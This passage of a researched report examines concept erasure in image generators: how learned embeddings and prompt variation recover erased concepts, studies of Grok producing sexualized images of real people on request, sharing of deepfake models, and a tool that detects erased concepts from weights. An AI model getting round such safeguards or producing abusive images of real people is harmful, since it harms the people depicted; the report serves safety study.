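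| Model and input | Images showing a church (%) | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, name | 79.6 | 2 |
| ESD, name | 0.8 | 373 |
| ESD, learned embedding | 87.4 | 2 |

The person who learns the embedding has to spend $t_1$, but anyone who receives a copy can skip that step and generate a church as quickly as with the original model. The file is tiny and works for everyone who downloads the same erased model, because the weights are identical.

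The middle row also shows that a low failure rate may give little protection against a patient user. At five seconds per image, 373 images take about half an hour. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the few images the classifier recognized really were churches.

People already share tools for image generators on a large scale. Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, studied more than 230,000 models on Civitai, the most active site for sharing open image generators and add-ons. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another site, Hugging Face (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*). People could use the same sites to share embeddings or prompts for defeating erasure, but this evidence doesn't show how often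 they do.

### What people do when misuse is easy or hard

No published study appears to measure whether erasure changes what real users generate. The available evidence concerns other safeguards, or systems with few safeguards.

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) analyzed about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had generated an image. In about 3% of them, Grok produced a sexualized image of a real person on request, and in nearly all of these the user referred to that person as someone other than themselves.

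The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Most users had only one case, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the total. An obstacle that stopped all the one-time requesters and none of the others would have prevented about 44% of the recorded cases. The true share could be lower, because the study sampled conversations and probably missed other requests by some apparent one-time requesters. But repeat requesters aren't necessarily skilled or determined. Grok required no skill, and some might have given up if it had refused.

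Convenience was part of the problem. People who wanted such images previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a picture, generate the image and post it somewhere else. Grok let them do all of this with a single public reply. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 incidents, which found substitute terms that people used to get past Grok's safeguards. Since the requests were public, other users could copy wording that worked.

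The closest evidence that technical obstacles change behavior comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, whose developers filtered explicit images from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that users had adapted from each generation of Stable Diffusion. The last column shows the ratio of models tagged as explicit to other models.

| Base model | Models tagged as explicit | Explicit models per other model |
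|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 2 had about 1/200 as many explicit models as version 1, but the ratios imply that it also had about 1/80 as many other models (roughly 930 compared with 75,700). Most of the drop therefore reflects version 2's general unpopularity. Relative to other models, explicit ones fell by about 60%.

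The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a user who wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce explicit images, but another user complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. People could keep using version 1 or switch to SDXL, so the counts don't show whether they made fewer explicit images overall. Explicit images also aren't necessarily abusive. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't directly analyze how safeguards affect harm, because developers report so little about their safeguards. None of the technical reports for ten popular open video generators mentioned concept erasure.

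Creţu and colleagues are more pessimistic about filtering. They trained generators on data with most pictures of children removed, then tested whether the models could still combine concepts, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. At most 12 prompts were enough to get such a picture from the filtered models with high probability. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children removed nearly all the difficulty that filtering had added. They conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to downloadable ones.

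These findings are compatible with erasure reducing misuse by casual users. Having to try twelve prompts is a minor obstacle for a determined person, but someone acting on impulse might stop after two or three. Creţu and colleagues measured how many attempts the task takes but did not measure when people give up.

### Three ways to deploy an erased model

The value of erasure also depends on how the developer releases the model.

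| Deployment | The determined user's options | The developer's options after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with filters | Try different wording or upload a picture | Block prompts, ban users or replace the model |
| Downloadable model, original also public | Download the original | Almost none |
| Downloadable model, original never released | Recover the concept or use another developer's model | Release a better version and ask websites to remove harmful add-ons |

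On a hosted service, erasure is a second barrier alongside the filters. A filter that checks finished images can catch an erased concept, such as a church, whether the user asked for it plainly or found a recovery prompt. Suppose an erased model draws a church in 4% of attempts and the filter misses 5% of churches. If these failures are unrelated, 0.2% of attempts produce a church that passes the filter. An attacker who keeps changing the prompt will look for images that get past both barriers, so the protection would be weaker than this figure suggests.

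Civitai has tried concept suppression on its own service. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an embedding that the site automatically added to prompts with mature themes to discourage the model from drawing children. In April 2024, Civitai announced that it was testing SPM, the erasure method that adds small modules to the denoiser, for a similar purpose. In the announcement, it reported promising results but described them only in general terms.

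Erasure protects image editing less well. The Grok cases mostly involved edits to existing pictures, and in *M-ErasureBench*, latents made from pictures of an erased object nearly always brought it back. A service that accepts uploads therefore needs filters that examine the pictures themselves.

If the original model is also public, erasure does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a user who wants the concept can download the original. Most of the research uses erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original is public. A case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) reports that models based on an early public version of Stable Diffusion remained the most popular choice in dark-web communities that produce child abuse images. These offenders have no reason to attack a safer model. Erasure still helps people who choose the erased version, such as a school that wants an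 image generator without nudity.

Erasure can reduce misuse of a downloadable model the most if the developer never releases the original. Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux generators, describes such a case in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Before releasing its FLUX.2 models, the company filtered the training data and then used several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts. An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models with nearly 4,000 prompts, including disguised requests and uploaded images, and human labelers judged the results. The fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models.

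This is good evidence that suppression makes a model harder to misuse through prompts and uploads. It is much weaker evidence about misuse by someone who has the weights, because the attacks Black Forest Labs describes don't include learned embeddings or gradient searches. The company acknowledges that the tests could not measure resistance to fine-tuning. It expects the safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an attacker needs. The license for its largest open model also requires filters or manual review, according to the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, but the company can't withdraw every copy if someone finds a way around the safeguards.

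Better resistance to fine-tuning would make this kind of release safer. Kamachee and colleagues cite an erasure method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. But a user who can't easily restore a concept may switch to another generator. In Cinder's tests, other popular open models had more than ten times as many vulnerabilities as the FLUX.2 models.

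Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are worthwhile even while less protected models exist. They compare the problem to digital piracy, citing a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find it. They also point out that many people who make abusive images are teenagers with little technical skill. The comparison makes an effect on casual users plausible, but it can't show how large the effect of erasure would be, because someone who wants an abusive image, unlike someone who wants a film, has no legal substitute and may look harder for another tool.

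### When erasure reveals what was erased

Releasing an erased model can also expose information the developer meant to keep private. In October 2026, *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* introduced TRACER, a tool that identifies erased concepts by comparing the erased model's weights with the original's.

The paper tests TRACER on models with up to 20 objects or artists' styles erased. An identification counted as correct only if it included every erased concept and nothing else. For most combinations of erasure method and number of concepts, all of TRACER's identifications were correct. Its lowest score on image generators was 92%, for ESD models with ten styles erased. A search that compared images from the original and erased models found only 16.2% of the erased objects when five had been erased with ESD, even though it was given the number of erased objects.

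This could matter to people who ask a developer to remove their likeness for privacy. The original model can already draw them, so TRACER wouldn't newly enable an attacker to make pictures of them. But it could reveal who had made these confidential requests, and attackers could use that information to choose targets.

The paper uses this risk as motivation but doesn't demonstrate it. It leaves faces out of the tests because, in preliminary checks, the erasure methods also damaged the models' ability to draw other things, which made the weight changes harder to interpret. TRACER can identify a person only if their name is on the attacker's list of candidates. This may protect people who aren't on the list, but a list of celebrities or politicians is easy to obtain.

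If the training data contained too few pictures of a little-known person for the model to imitate them, erasing that person would provide little protection from requests by name, but it might still leave a trace of the name in the weights.

TRACER compares an erased model with its original, so it doesn't work on a hosted service with private weights or on a downloadable model whose original was never released. The privacy risk is therefore greatest when both versions are public, which is also when erasure does least to prevent deliberate misuse.
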